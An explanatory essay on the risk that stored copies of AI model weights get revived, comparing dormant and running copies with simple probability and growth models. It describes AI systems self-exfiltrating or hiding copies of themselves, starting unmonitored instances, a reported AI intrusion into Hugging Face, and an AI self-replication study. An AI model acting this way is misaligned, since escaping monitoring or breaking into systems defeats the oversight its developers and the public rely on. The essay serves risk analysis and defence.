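# Dormant copies of AI models and the risk of their reactivation

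## What a dormant copy is and how it differs from a running system

When nobody is using it, an AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is a file. The file contains the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The computer loads the weights into memory, takes in some text, then repeatedly calculates the next piece of text and adds it to the input. Each such execution is a running instance, and a popular model has many at once, all from the same weights.

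Stopping an instance ends the calculation and frees the memory. The file stays as it was. Ordinary use reads the weights without changing them, so a new instance can start from the same file a minute later or ten years later. A stored set of weights that no computer is currently running is a dormant copy, and starting an instance from it is revival, or reactivation. People who talk of shutting down a dangerous AI usually mean stopping its instances. That leaves open how much danger remains in the stored copies, and how it compares with the danger from a system already running. (Smallpox raises a similar question, since laboratory freezers still hold the virus decades after the last outbreak.)

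An instance by itself only turns text into text. To get work out of it, developers wrap it in a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) lists what current harnesses supply, including the objective, checks on the result, and rules for retrying and stopping. People call a model in a scaffold an AI agent. The scaffold is not part of the weights, so a revived model may run in a different one. Someone who revived a 2026 model in 2031 would presumably use the best scaffold available then, and the model might be able to do more than it could when it was stored.

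The kind of revival a developer has most reason to fear is a rogue deployment. The term comes from *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may work against their developers. The essay assumes a model powerful enough to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe if nobody took precautions, which is not true of most models in storage today. The developer of such a model applies safety measures to every deployment, including those inside the company. For example, a weaker, trusted model might check what the strong one does, while security measures make the weights hard to steal. A deployment is rogue if the model runs anywhere without those measures. The essay gives three examples: an AI that hacks its own data centre and runs itself there in secret, an AI that copies itself to unmonitored servers, and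 a thief who runs the stolen model in their own data centre.

Redwood Research is worried mainly because starting an unguarded instance of an AI is much easier than causing a catastrophe. An AI that is not wildly more capable than people would need a long series of actions to amass wealth, build weapons or gain mass influence, and each action would give the safety measures another chance to catch it. Given access to the weights and a machine to run them on, starting an unguarded instance might take only twenty lines of Python. The likely route to catastrophe therefore begins with this short step, and a dormant copy provides most of what it requires. The unguarded instance then carries out the longer series of actions without supervision.

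Revival and rogue deployment overlap but are not the same. A developer that restarts an archived model under its usual monitoring has revived it without creating a rogue deployment. A hobbyist who downloads an openly published model runs it without the developer's monitoring but with the developer's permission. Redwood Research's scheme fits models that a developer means to keep to itself, and it offers little guidance on the hobbyist's case.

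### Who holds the copies

How hard a dormant copy is to revive depends first on who has it.

A developer's archive is the most controlled case, because the developer knows where the file is, can list the people with access, and can delete it. Reviving the model takes either permission or a breach, and Redwood Research describes several breaches in which the file never leaves the building. Employees might run the model for personal gain or out of fanaticism. Senior leaders might use it in a power struggle. Hackers who fail to get the weights out might run the model inside the company and operate it from outside. An AI doing software development on a machine that holds its own weights could start an unmonitored instance of itself there. Redwood Research suggests that these internal deployments may be a bigger problem than theft, because a simple cap on how much data can leave the data centre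 might catch someone removing a large file. However, internal deployments are easier to end, because the developer knows which building to shut down.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. People have copied the weights to an unknown number of machines, and deleting the original file does not delete those copies.

Stolen and leaked copies can differ in how many people are able to run them. A thief, whether a criminal group or an intelligence service, may have good reason to keep the file private, in which case only a few people can run it. Redwood Research expects whoever runs such a copy to train it further to remove its safety training. A copy leaked onto a public file-sharing network is in practice an open-weight model, regardless of its licence.

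The last kind of dormant copy is one that an AI agent has placed on a rented server or a hacked machine. The developer may not know that it exists. The agent that made the copy could start it, and so could a timed program the agent left behind, another AI that knows where the copy is, or the machine's owner, after finding the file by chance.

Anyone with the hardware can revive a model whose weights have been published or have leaked into public circulation. Only someone with access to the copy can revive one that is archived, stolen but held privately, or hidden. But a single public upload would make any of these copies available to everyone, and this can't be reversed.

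Dormant copies hidden by AI agents are the kind least certain to exist. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four things that news coverage tends to conflate: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. The first two had happened by October 2026, while the other two remained, in Sourbut's words, "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system by technical means or trickery, as human criminals do daily. Sourbut's running example is the intrusion that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced in July 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that OpenAI's own models carried it out.

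Breaking in and breaking out both require an instance that is already running, and neither has to leave a copy behind. If an agent reaches beyond its test environment while its weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can end the episode by stopping the model. If the agent takes its weights too, the files remain even if people stop every instance they can find. With such an escape, AI agents as well as people would begin adding to the stock of dormant copies. Insider infiltration, if it means an AI working from within against the organisation that runs it, would resemble Redwood Research's concept of a rogue internal deployment and would involve the developer's own copy.

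### Why someone would start one

A dormant copy may be revived by accident, out of curiosity, because users want the model back, out of malice, or by another AI. The likely cause depends on who holds the copy. User demand mainly affects models in a developer's archive, because users can start an open-weight model themselves. Curiosity probably accounts for a large share of the revivals of published weights. An accidental revival requires the file to be near machines that can run it, so it is more likely in a busy data centre than from a disk in a cupboard. Redwood Research's list of breaches includes a related case, in which an employee skips a safety step out of laziness or incompetence. A malicious person could revive any copy they can get access to. Another AI would need access to the weights, which a company grants whenever it sets an agent to work on the systems that store and run its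 models.

Why someone revives a dormant copy also helps predict what happens next. A company that brings a model back because customers asked for it will normally restore the monitoring too. A curious hobbyist adds no monitoring but seldom has a harmful purpose. A thief may have removed the safety training before the first run. The number of revivals is therefore a poor measure of danger, because a thousand downloads by enthusiasts could matter less than one by someone planning harm.

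### What dormancy prevents and what it hides

A dormant copy cannot act. If catastrophe takes a long series of actions, as Redwood Research argues, a stored copy has taken none of them and will take none until somebody starts the copy.

A dormant copy also cannot acquire anything. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about which AI should answer for a harm, rests much of its case on the resource constraint thesis, the claim that an AI agent needs money, energy and above all computing power to pursue any goal, and cannot run at all without computing power. The article proposes using this need to influence AI agents by having them act through a new kind of corporation that loses assets when it breaks the law. A dormant copy has no assets to lose and needs only disk space, so this approach has no effect on it in storage. It starts to have an effect when the copy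 is revived, because somebody then has to find hardware and pay for it.

A stored copy does not learn either. A small simulation by Shkolnikov happens to show why this can be a disadvantage. Controllers made of only twenty numbers each steered a simulated body towards food, and those that stayed near the food lasted longer and left more descendants. Partway through one version, Shkolnikov reversed the left and right readings of the food sensor. A controller frozen with the old mapping steered away from the food, while a population that could still adapt acquired a new mapping. A language model is much less limited because an operator can put recent information into its input, but its weights contain nothing about the security holes that defenders have closed, or the passwords they have changed, since its training ended.

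A dormant copy cannot respond to defenders. A running rogue agent might move to another server, make more copies or mislead the people looking for it. A stored file can do none of this, so anyone who finds it and has the right access can delete it.

A dormant copy does, however, have one large advantage for anyone who wants it to survive: it produces no activity to observe. The control methods that Redwood Research favours rely on inspecting what a model does, and a stored file does nothing. A defender may get one good chance to notice a theft, while a very large file is crossing the network. After that, the stored copy produces no traffic, electricity bill or strange behaviour. A search of the disk would find it, but someone must first have a reason to search there and the right to do so. Inactivity makes a dormant copy harmless for now, but it also makes such copies hard to count. A defender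 who has stopped every visible instance therefore cannot infer from the lack of activity that no copies remain.

### The same model or the same agent

Starting the file brings back the model but may not bring back the agent that somebody stopped. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes three places where an agent's information can be stored: the weights, the current context (the text the model is working from in this session) and external memory, such as a database of notes. The weights may encode general knowledge and behavioural tendencies, while the agent's record of its own past is mainly in the context and external memory. Its goals can be in any of the three.

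If an agent spent three weeks on a fraud and then lost everything except its weights, reviving it would produce a model with the same skills but no record of the accounts it had opened. The model might begin another fraud if the inclination to defraud came from training, but it might not if the inclination came from an instruction in the lost notes. Shkolnikov warns that misalignment and corrupted data can persist in systems that keep state from one task to the next, so a developer who replaced the model but kept the notes could carry the problem over. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* also points out that further training can write new information into the weights, and that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can pass some knowledge and tendencies to a different model.

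*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) goes furthest in separating the agent from the model. It defines the part that must persist as P = (I, M, B), where I is a stored description of the agent's identity, M is its private memory and unfinished work, and B is its "body", meaning the code, prompts, tools and policies. The language model, the harness, the host machine, and points of contact such as chat accounts are all replaceable. On this definition, the weights alone are not enough to bring an agent back, and they are not strictly necessary because another model can take their place.

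Zhao and Zhao tested the idea with a software agent called Enoch. It kept its identity record, memory, code version and task numbers through a change of host, a switch from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and a change of chat service. In a supervised trial, it moved from Codex to another system, Muse, and back five times, completing each task on the first attempt. It also recovered from one planned interruption without repeating the job. This is good evidence that the records survive a change of model, but it doesn't show that the agent behaves the same way afterwards, and Zhao and Zhao don't claim that it does. This is a serious gap in assessing danger, because the agent's competence and inclinations are likely to change with the model.

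Zhao and Zhao's migration procedure can refer to an agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that let it use email, bank accounts or servers, without exporting them, so the new host supplies its own. The procedure also blocks the old execution before the new one starts, by raising a counter that every cooperating program checks before it acts. A malicious copy would skip this check, and if it has working credentials, the scheme can't guarantee that it will be blocked. Zhao and Zhao say that stopping such a copy requires revoking the credentials, or enforcement by the services it uses or by some outside authority. This is fairly good news for a defender, because cancelling a password is much easier than finding every copy of a file, and it removes a large part of what made the old agent effective.

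*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) argues that current agents are fragile because their identity is held in a single memory store. It proposes spreading that identity across several "anchors", by analogy with how human identity survives brain damage. Such an agent would recover better from a crash, but also from an attempt to get rid of it.

Whether a revived copy is the same agent is in dispute, partly because people want the answer for different purposes. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the question of which of two copies is the original as a practical one of accountability and trust. For Zhao and Zhao, the answer depends on lineage and authority. If an agent's directory is copied to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier, so the identifier cannot settle which is entitled to continue. Restarting a stopped agent in its own environment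 preserves it, running one checkpoint twice creates two claimants with a shared past, and setting up an independently governed version creates a new agent. A stolen copy under a thief's control seems closest to this last case, even if it remembers everything.

Arbel and colleagues instead distinguish AI agents by their goals. In their opening story, set in 2030, a household's Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and they ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. They argue that identical copies may pursue competing goals and separate AI entities may share the same goals, so neither the model nor the instance reliably identifies an agent. They call sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals "thick" identification, while "thin" identification only ties an AI's action to a responsible human. Thin identification looks easier for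 a revived copy, because somebody usually started it, though in the story some of the AI agents involved had vanished months before investigators arrived.

The dispute over whether a revived copy is the same agent mostly doesn't affect the risk, because the ability to write malware or run a fraud comes back largely with the weights. It matters when the danger is a particular unfinished scheme, since continuing the scheme also requires the original system's memory and credentials. A defender who destroys those reduces that danger even if the weights survive.

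## Calculating the risk of a dormant copy against a running one

A dormant copy does nothing until somebody starts it, so its risk is the chance of a revival multiplied by the harm a revival would do. A running instance needs no revival, so its risk is just the harm it would do. To compare the two, we need a formula for the chance of a revival and an equation for what happens afterwards. The worked examples use round numbers for the rates and stock sizes to keep the arithmetic simple, and these are not estimates for any real model.

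### The chance of a revival

Suppose that N dormant copies exist and that each has a chance r per year of coming back into use. Together they produce Nr revivals a year on average, or NrT over T years. To find the chance of at least one, divide the T years into a large number n of short periods. The chance of a revival in each period is about NrT/n, so the chance of getting through all n periods without one is (1 − NrT/n)^n. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−NrT), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one revival is therefore:

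1 − exp(−NrT)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, except that an atom can decay only once. Running a dormant copy leaves its file on the disk, so reactivations don't reduce the number of copies that can be run.

If r is 0.1% a year, a developer who keeps two copies for ten years has NrT = 2 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.02, which gives about a 2% chance of a revival. With a thousand copies, NrT reaches 1 in a single year, and the chance is 63%.

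| Copies (N) | Years (T) | Expected revivals (NrT) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 63% |

Suppose defenders find and destroy 900 of the thousand copies. The chance of at least one revival within a year falls from 63% to 9.5%, but the chance within ten years is 63%, because a hundred copies kept for ten years add up to as many copy-years as a thousand kept for one. Destroying the 900 copies lengthens the average wait for the first revival from one year to ten and cuts the expected number of revivals in any period by 90%. How much this helps depends on whether a revival in year ten would do as much harm as one today.

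When NrT is small, the chance of a revival is about NrT, so destroying half the copies halves the risk. Once NrT is above about 3, the chance is over 95%, and destroying half the copies hardly lowers it. NrT is far above 3 for popular open-weight models because people start them every day, so the harm is the only uncertain part of the calculation for those models.

Real copies also differ in how likely anyone is to start them, so Nr becomes the sum of the individual rates, and a few exposed copies can add more risk than a large number of forgotten ones. If 990 forgotten copies each have a revival rate of 0.05% a year and ten exposed copies each have a rate of 5%, destroying 900 of the forgotten copies leaves a 42% chance of a revival within a year. Destroying only the ten exposed ones leaves 39%. A defender with limited time should therefore target the copies that people are likely to run,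 and should not measure success by the number of files deleted.

### When revivals come together

The formula assumes that revivals are independent, meaning that one copy's revival doesn't make another's more likely. Several ordinary events would break this assumption.

Suppose that in one year out of a hundred someone publishes a guide to running the model, that the guide leads the holders of one copy in ten to start theirs, and that nobody starts a copy in any other year. Each copy's average rate is still 1% × 10% = 0.1% a year, and a thousand copies still produce an average of one revival a year. But the chance of any revival in a given year is now only 1%, instead of the 63% it would be if copies were started independently, and about a hundred copies are revived at once in the year the guide appears. Destroying 900 copies barely changes the chance of a year with revivals, but it cuts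 the number in that year from about a hundred to about ten. That could matter a great deal, because the people who shut down rogue instances can handle only so many at a time.

A fall in hardware prices would raise r more slowly, among everyone who had wanted to run the model but couldn't afford to. Unlike the interest in a new guide, the increase would probably not fade after a year.

An AI agent searching for copies would need to find only one file, which it could then duplicate, so the other 999 copies only shorten the search. If the copies sit on random machines, destroying 90% of them makes the search about ten times as long. Destroying copies doesn't hinder an agent that already has a list of locations unless those copies are on the list.

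Uncertainty about r has a similar effect to a shared event, because any error in r applies to all the copies. Say r is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, which averages to 0.1%. A thousand copies then have either a 9.5% or an 85% chance of a revival within a year, for an average of 47%. Using the average rate in the formula would give 63%, which is too high. If defenders could be sure of noticing any revival, a year without one would raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 86%.

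### Adding the instances already running

Let A be the number of running rogue instances. Each starts further instances of itself at rate b per year, and defenders remove each one at rate d per year. The dormant stock adds new ones at rate rN, so:

dA/dt = (b − d)A + rN

Suppose rN = 1, d = 12 and b = 2. The stock produces one revival a year, an instance survives for a month on average, and an instance that did survive for a whole year would start two others. Since most are gone long before that, each instance leaves an average of one sixth of a successor, and a family of instances soon dies out. The stock keeps starting new families, however. Setting dA/dt to zero gives the level at which A settles:

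A = rN/(d − b) = 1/(12 − 2) = 0.1

An average of 0.1 running instances means that usually none are running, but occasionally a revival produces one or two for some weeks. The average stays above zero as long as dormant copies exist, so defenders have to keep looking.

By the same equation, defenders facing a large outbreak should begin with the running instances. If a thousand are running at the start, about seven of them remain after six months and 0.1 after about eleven. The dormant stock maintains a level of 0.1 by itself, so until then most of the danger comes from the original thousand.

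The equation can also be used to compare one running instance with one dormant copy. A running instance and its successors will operate for a combined 1/(d − b) = 0.1 years before defenders have removed them all. A dormant copy kept for T years has an expected rT revivals, each followed by the same 0.1 years of operation, so its expected danger is rT times that of a running instance. At r = 0.1%, a hundred dormant copies kept for ten years are about as dangerous as one instance running today, if a revival does the same harm whenever it happens.

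Faster removal can substitute for destroying copies. Raising d from 12 to 22 halves the settled level, as does destroying half the stock. If d falls to 3 while b stays at 2, the same stock supports an average of one running instance, ten times as many as before. According to Sourbut, full escape by an AI was still hypothetical in October 2026, so b may be near zero for present models outside the laboratory. With b = 0 and d = 12, the settled level is 0.083, close to the 0.1 obtained with b = 2.

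If b exceeds d, the number of instances keeps growing. With the two rates reversed, so that b = 12 and d = 2, the number doubles about every 25 days. One running instance would become about 22,000 in a year without reactivations and about 24,000 with them, so the dormant stock brings the growth forward by three or four days. In practice, a shortage of hardware would slow the growth at some point. Destroying dormant files during such an outbreak would be a waste of effort, unless the outbreak depended on them in some way that the equation leaves out.

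If b exceeds d but nothing is running yet, the dormant copies are the only source of danger, and reviving one may be enough to start an outbreak. Defenders might still remove the first running copy before it copies itself, or remove its few successors. The chance that they fail and the number of running copies takes off is 1 − d/b, or five in six with these rates. Dormant copies therefore matter very little during an outbreak, and most before one that defenders couldn't contain or after one they have contained.

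The equation treats N as fixed, which is wrong if running instances leave hidden copies behind. If each left a hundred copies per year of operation, an average of 0.1 running instances would add ten copies a year. A stock of a thousand would then grow by 1% a year, and defenders could reverse that growth by deleting more than ten copies a year. If nobody deletes any, the danger slowly grows even though defenders remove every running instance within weeks.

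### How the harm from a revival changes with age

So far a revival in ten years' time has counted the same as one tomorrow. Suppose instead that the harm from a revival starts at h and halves every year, so that after t years it is h × 2^(−t). A stock that produces rN revivals a year then has a total expected harm, over all future time, of:

rN × h/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × rN × h

The total harm is finite, about 1.44 times the harm from one year at the starting level, although the chance of at least one revival still rises towards 100%. Half of the harm falls in the first year and seven eighths in the first three, so destroying the stock after three years prevents only the last eighth. On the same assumption, and at r = 0.1%, it takes about 700 dormant copies to match one instance running today, even if nobody ever deletes them.

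The 1.44 comes from the one-year halving time. A halving time of six months gives 0.72, and five years gives 7.2. The result therefore depends on how fast a revival becomes less harmful as the years pass, and on what causes that decline.

Some of the decline happens because companies change passwords and software makers fix flaws while the model is in storage. Defenders also get better tools, including newer AI models, and spend more on security after an attack.

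Publishing a fix can help attackers before it protects users, though, because it points to the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A model that has spent years on a disk could in principle do the same. Its knowledge of flaws would be out of date, but its skill at finding them may not be, and whoever starts it can paste in the latest fixes.

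Some dangers hardly fade at all. If a model can explain how to make a particular toxin or pathogen, the explanation will work as well in twenty years as it does now, unless someone develops a treatment or restricts the materials. Suppose 10% of the initial harm is of this lasting kind and the other 90% halves yearly. Over ten years the total is 2.3 times one year's harm at the starting level, and over fifty years it is 6.3 times. After about thirteen years the lasting part has contributed more than the fading part ever will. (With smallpox the trend is upwards, since fewer people are immune than when the virus last circulated.)

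### How fast a stored model falls behind

The risk also depends on how a model's abilities compare with those of other models. A stolen copy of an old model gives criminals little if they can freely download a better one. Several groups have measured how long published models take to match the most capable models of the time.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and the other 29 days had passed since then. A dormant copy likewise falls a day further behind with each day in storage. How much ability that represents depends on how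 fast other models improve. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lags are longer.

Other general measures give similar results. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They found that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in ability about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier finding, from October 2025, that the average lag was three months.

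In hacking, the lag looks somewhat longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it used only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but that it was well short of the best closed American models.

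AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing, but the next measurement doesn't fit a steady trend. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They used a different index, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a range of about three to seven months covers all of these 2026 results.

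This range is roughly how long a stolen frontier model stays more capable than anything the thief could freely download. After that, anyone can download an equivalent, so destroying the thief's copy removes little of the total danger. The total danger may well have risen by then, because many more people have the same ability. The harm attributed to a stored copy in the calculation can therefore decline either because the world is better defended or because the same threat is available elsewhere.

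The hacking ability of frontier models is growing quickly. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model stored for one year would face newer models able to handle tasks almost six times as long. At AISI's previous estimate of a doubling every eight months, the tasks would be 2.8 times as long. Defenders would have a considerable advantage over someone using the old model, but only if they used the newer ones.

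### How an old model can improve

A stored model may become more capable after someone revives it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of these, giving a model more computing power while it works out an answer, requires no change to the weights, so a person who revives an old model can use it at once.

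Further training can do more. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. The company says that the new model uses the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai had let the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Someone with a copy of GLM-5.2 and enough money could have attempted similar training. Most thieves and hobbyists couldn't match Z.ai's training, but they don't have to if Z.ai or someone else publishes the improved version.

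The effect of a better scaffold on an unchanged model is harder to isolate. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models alone materially understates the risk of cyberattacks, because the attacker is the model together with its harness, tools and degree of autonomy. Booz Allen is a defence consultancy that stands to gain from alarm about cyberattacks, but the argument is sound. In AISI's test of the long attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model for eleven steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A better scaffold might help with planning, but probably wouldn't supply the missing skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

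Improvements of this kind slow the decline in harm. If better defences halve the harm each year while better scaffolds raise it by half, harm falls by only a quarter each year. The total expected harm is then about 3.5 times one year's harm at the starting level, compared with 1.44 times without the better scaffolds. If scaffolds doubled the harm each year, they would cancel the improvement in defences, and every further year of storage would be as dangerous as the first. In the growth equation, better scaffolds could likewise raise b, and better defences could raise d.

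### Is a stored file harmless?

Dormant copies do no harm while they stay dormant, but their future risk is low only if rN is small or a revival would do little damage. Two well-guarded copies of a weak model are close to harmless, but a thousand copies of a model that can break into hospitals are not, even if all of them are dormant today. The common position that a stored file is harmless until someone misuses it overlooks this future risk. It also leaves out the possibility that a revived model pursues harmful aims of its own, with no human intending any misuse.

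A more careful version of the argument is that people will run the model but the damage will be limited. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, made this argument about hacking in autumn 2026. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, then reached a similar level, and more than a month later Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April.

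Then came a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely keeps to the earlier view but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word. Lambert still expects that an attacker would need several things to go right. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal must also get people to visit a malicious website. This is a good reason to keep the estimate of harm per revival well below the worst case. However, a quiet month was never strong evidence of safety, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims need time to notice. The October disclosures are also ambiguous, because flaws that defenders find and report look much the same in the statistics as flaws that came to light through attacks.

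### Is an open release a permanent hazard?

The opposite position is that a dangerous model, once published, stays dangerous permanently. AISI describes open release of a highly capable hacking model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and its built-in refusals may do little to prevent misuse even before anyone trains them away. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They published the test through Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of recent open models.

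This means that N can't be brought back to zero and that the developer can't control r. Revivals are then certain, but the harm may not be permanent, because h can still fall. The position is strongest for knowledge that stays useful, such as how to make a weapon, and weakest for attacks on software that people regularly update. It also suggests treating the decision to publish differently from the decision to store, because a developer can still delete a stored model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

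One response is to stop such models from spreading at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a nonproliferation policy modelled on controls over weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced AI chips, developers would guard their weights against theft, and safeguards would make the models refuse dangerous requests. These measures are meant to keep N near zero for people like terrorists. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects that this would require too much. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable to some degree only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI chips are a weaker bottleneck, because a given ability needs fewer of them every year.

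### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner builds an alternative on that last point. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Training the most advanced model at any time takes enormous computing resources, so a government can keep track of the few organisations able to do it. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level. The first model to reach it may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls until enforcing a control policy would mean watching almost everyone with a good computer. Toner wrote that this often takes only a couple of years. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance even sooner, within a year.

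Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it spreads widely an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Against cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI models into defensive software and planning for recovery. Against biological attacks, Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a related case earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, for reducing the harm from a given ability at a given level of spread. In the terms used here, that means accepting N and reducing h.

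The buffer can be longer or shorter. Toner supports keeping frontier models private for a while, and also better forecasting so that defenders can start earlier. Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about trying to prevent the spread indefinitely.

Anthropic came close to a real trial of the idea when it shared Mythos Preview with selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues put the defenders' head start at about five months before attackers could get comparable models. Z.ai added a short delay by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety testing with chosen partners. It then released them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Finding so many flaws is a substantial achievement, but somebody still has to fix them and get the fixes to users. The strain on security teams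 in October suggests that much of this work remained.

The value of a five-month buffer depends on how fast defenders improve. If harm halves every year, five months reduces it by a quarter. If an emergency effort halves it every three months, the reduction is 68%. If it takes three years to halve, as it might for organisations with old equipment and little money, the reduction is only 9%. This partly supports an objection from Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang does. A few months may be enough for a browser maker but nearly useless for a hospital.

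Toner concedes much of this. If AI advances very fast, several threats could arrive together, and the buffers might be too short for any of them. New techniques could also suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. The training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 is a mild example. This is a particular problem with dormant copies, because defenders may have prepared for what the old model could do at its release. In the comments, a reader worried that a society that lets models spread might be unable to change course. That seems right for models already published, though a government could still restrict the next one. Another reader asked why society shouldn't slow the technology down instead. That would lengthen every buffer, but it would be hard to get the developers to agree.

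Toner also limits the argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would protect people from an AI that escapes human control. The growth equation supports this caution. Each improvement in defence removes some of the harm done by criminals who use a model as a tool. But if a model copies itself faster than defenders can remove it, partial improvements only slow its spread and make each revival less likely to take off. Once one does, the number of instances still grows. Defenders would need to get d above b before the first revival, and they can't tell from a dormant copy when that will be.

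## What it takes to run a stored model again

How often dormant models are revived depends on who wants them running and how hard they are to run. Whoever revives a dormant copy needs intact weights, software that can read them, enough memory, electricity, and either money or access to somebody else's machines. The model also needs a scaffold to do more than chat. A person with ordinary computing skills can usually arrange all of this. An AI agent acting alone would also have to find a machine, get into it and keep the new instance running, which is much harder.

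### The file and the software

Developers usually split a large model across many files, each with some of its layers. If one file is missing, the others are close to useless, because every calculation passes through all the layers. Slight damage matters less, because small errors in most of the weights have little effect. Anyone with a damaged copy of an open-weight model can download a new one. Running an encrypted copy also requires the key.

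The weights are only numbers, so the program that runs them needs a description of how the layers fit together. It also needs the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the pieces that the model reads and writes. Developers of open-weight models publish these parts with the weights, and free programs such as vLLM can run most of the popular models. A thief who took only the weights of a private model would have to reconstruct the other parts, which a skilled engineer could probably do.

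Old software often fails to install on new machines, and this could become a real obstacle after ten years in storage, but AI agents are getting good at solving such problems. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) at Anthropic asked a small model with 9 billion parameters (individual weights) to get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. The model it installed was Llama 3.1 8B, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the weights were more than two years old. But Llama is one of the best-supported models in the world, and an obscure private model would be harder to install.

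### Memory

The memory a model's weights take up, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the number of bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 15 GB, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each needs 1,000 GB, which takes eight of Nvidia's H200 AI chips, with 141 GB of memory each. The remaining 128 GB can hold the intermediate results that build up as the model works through a long text.

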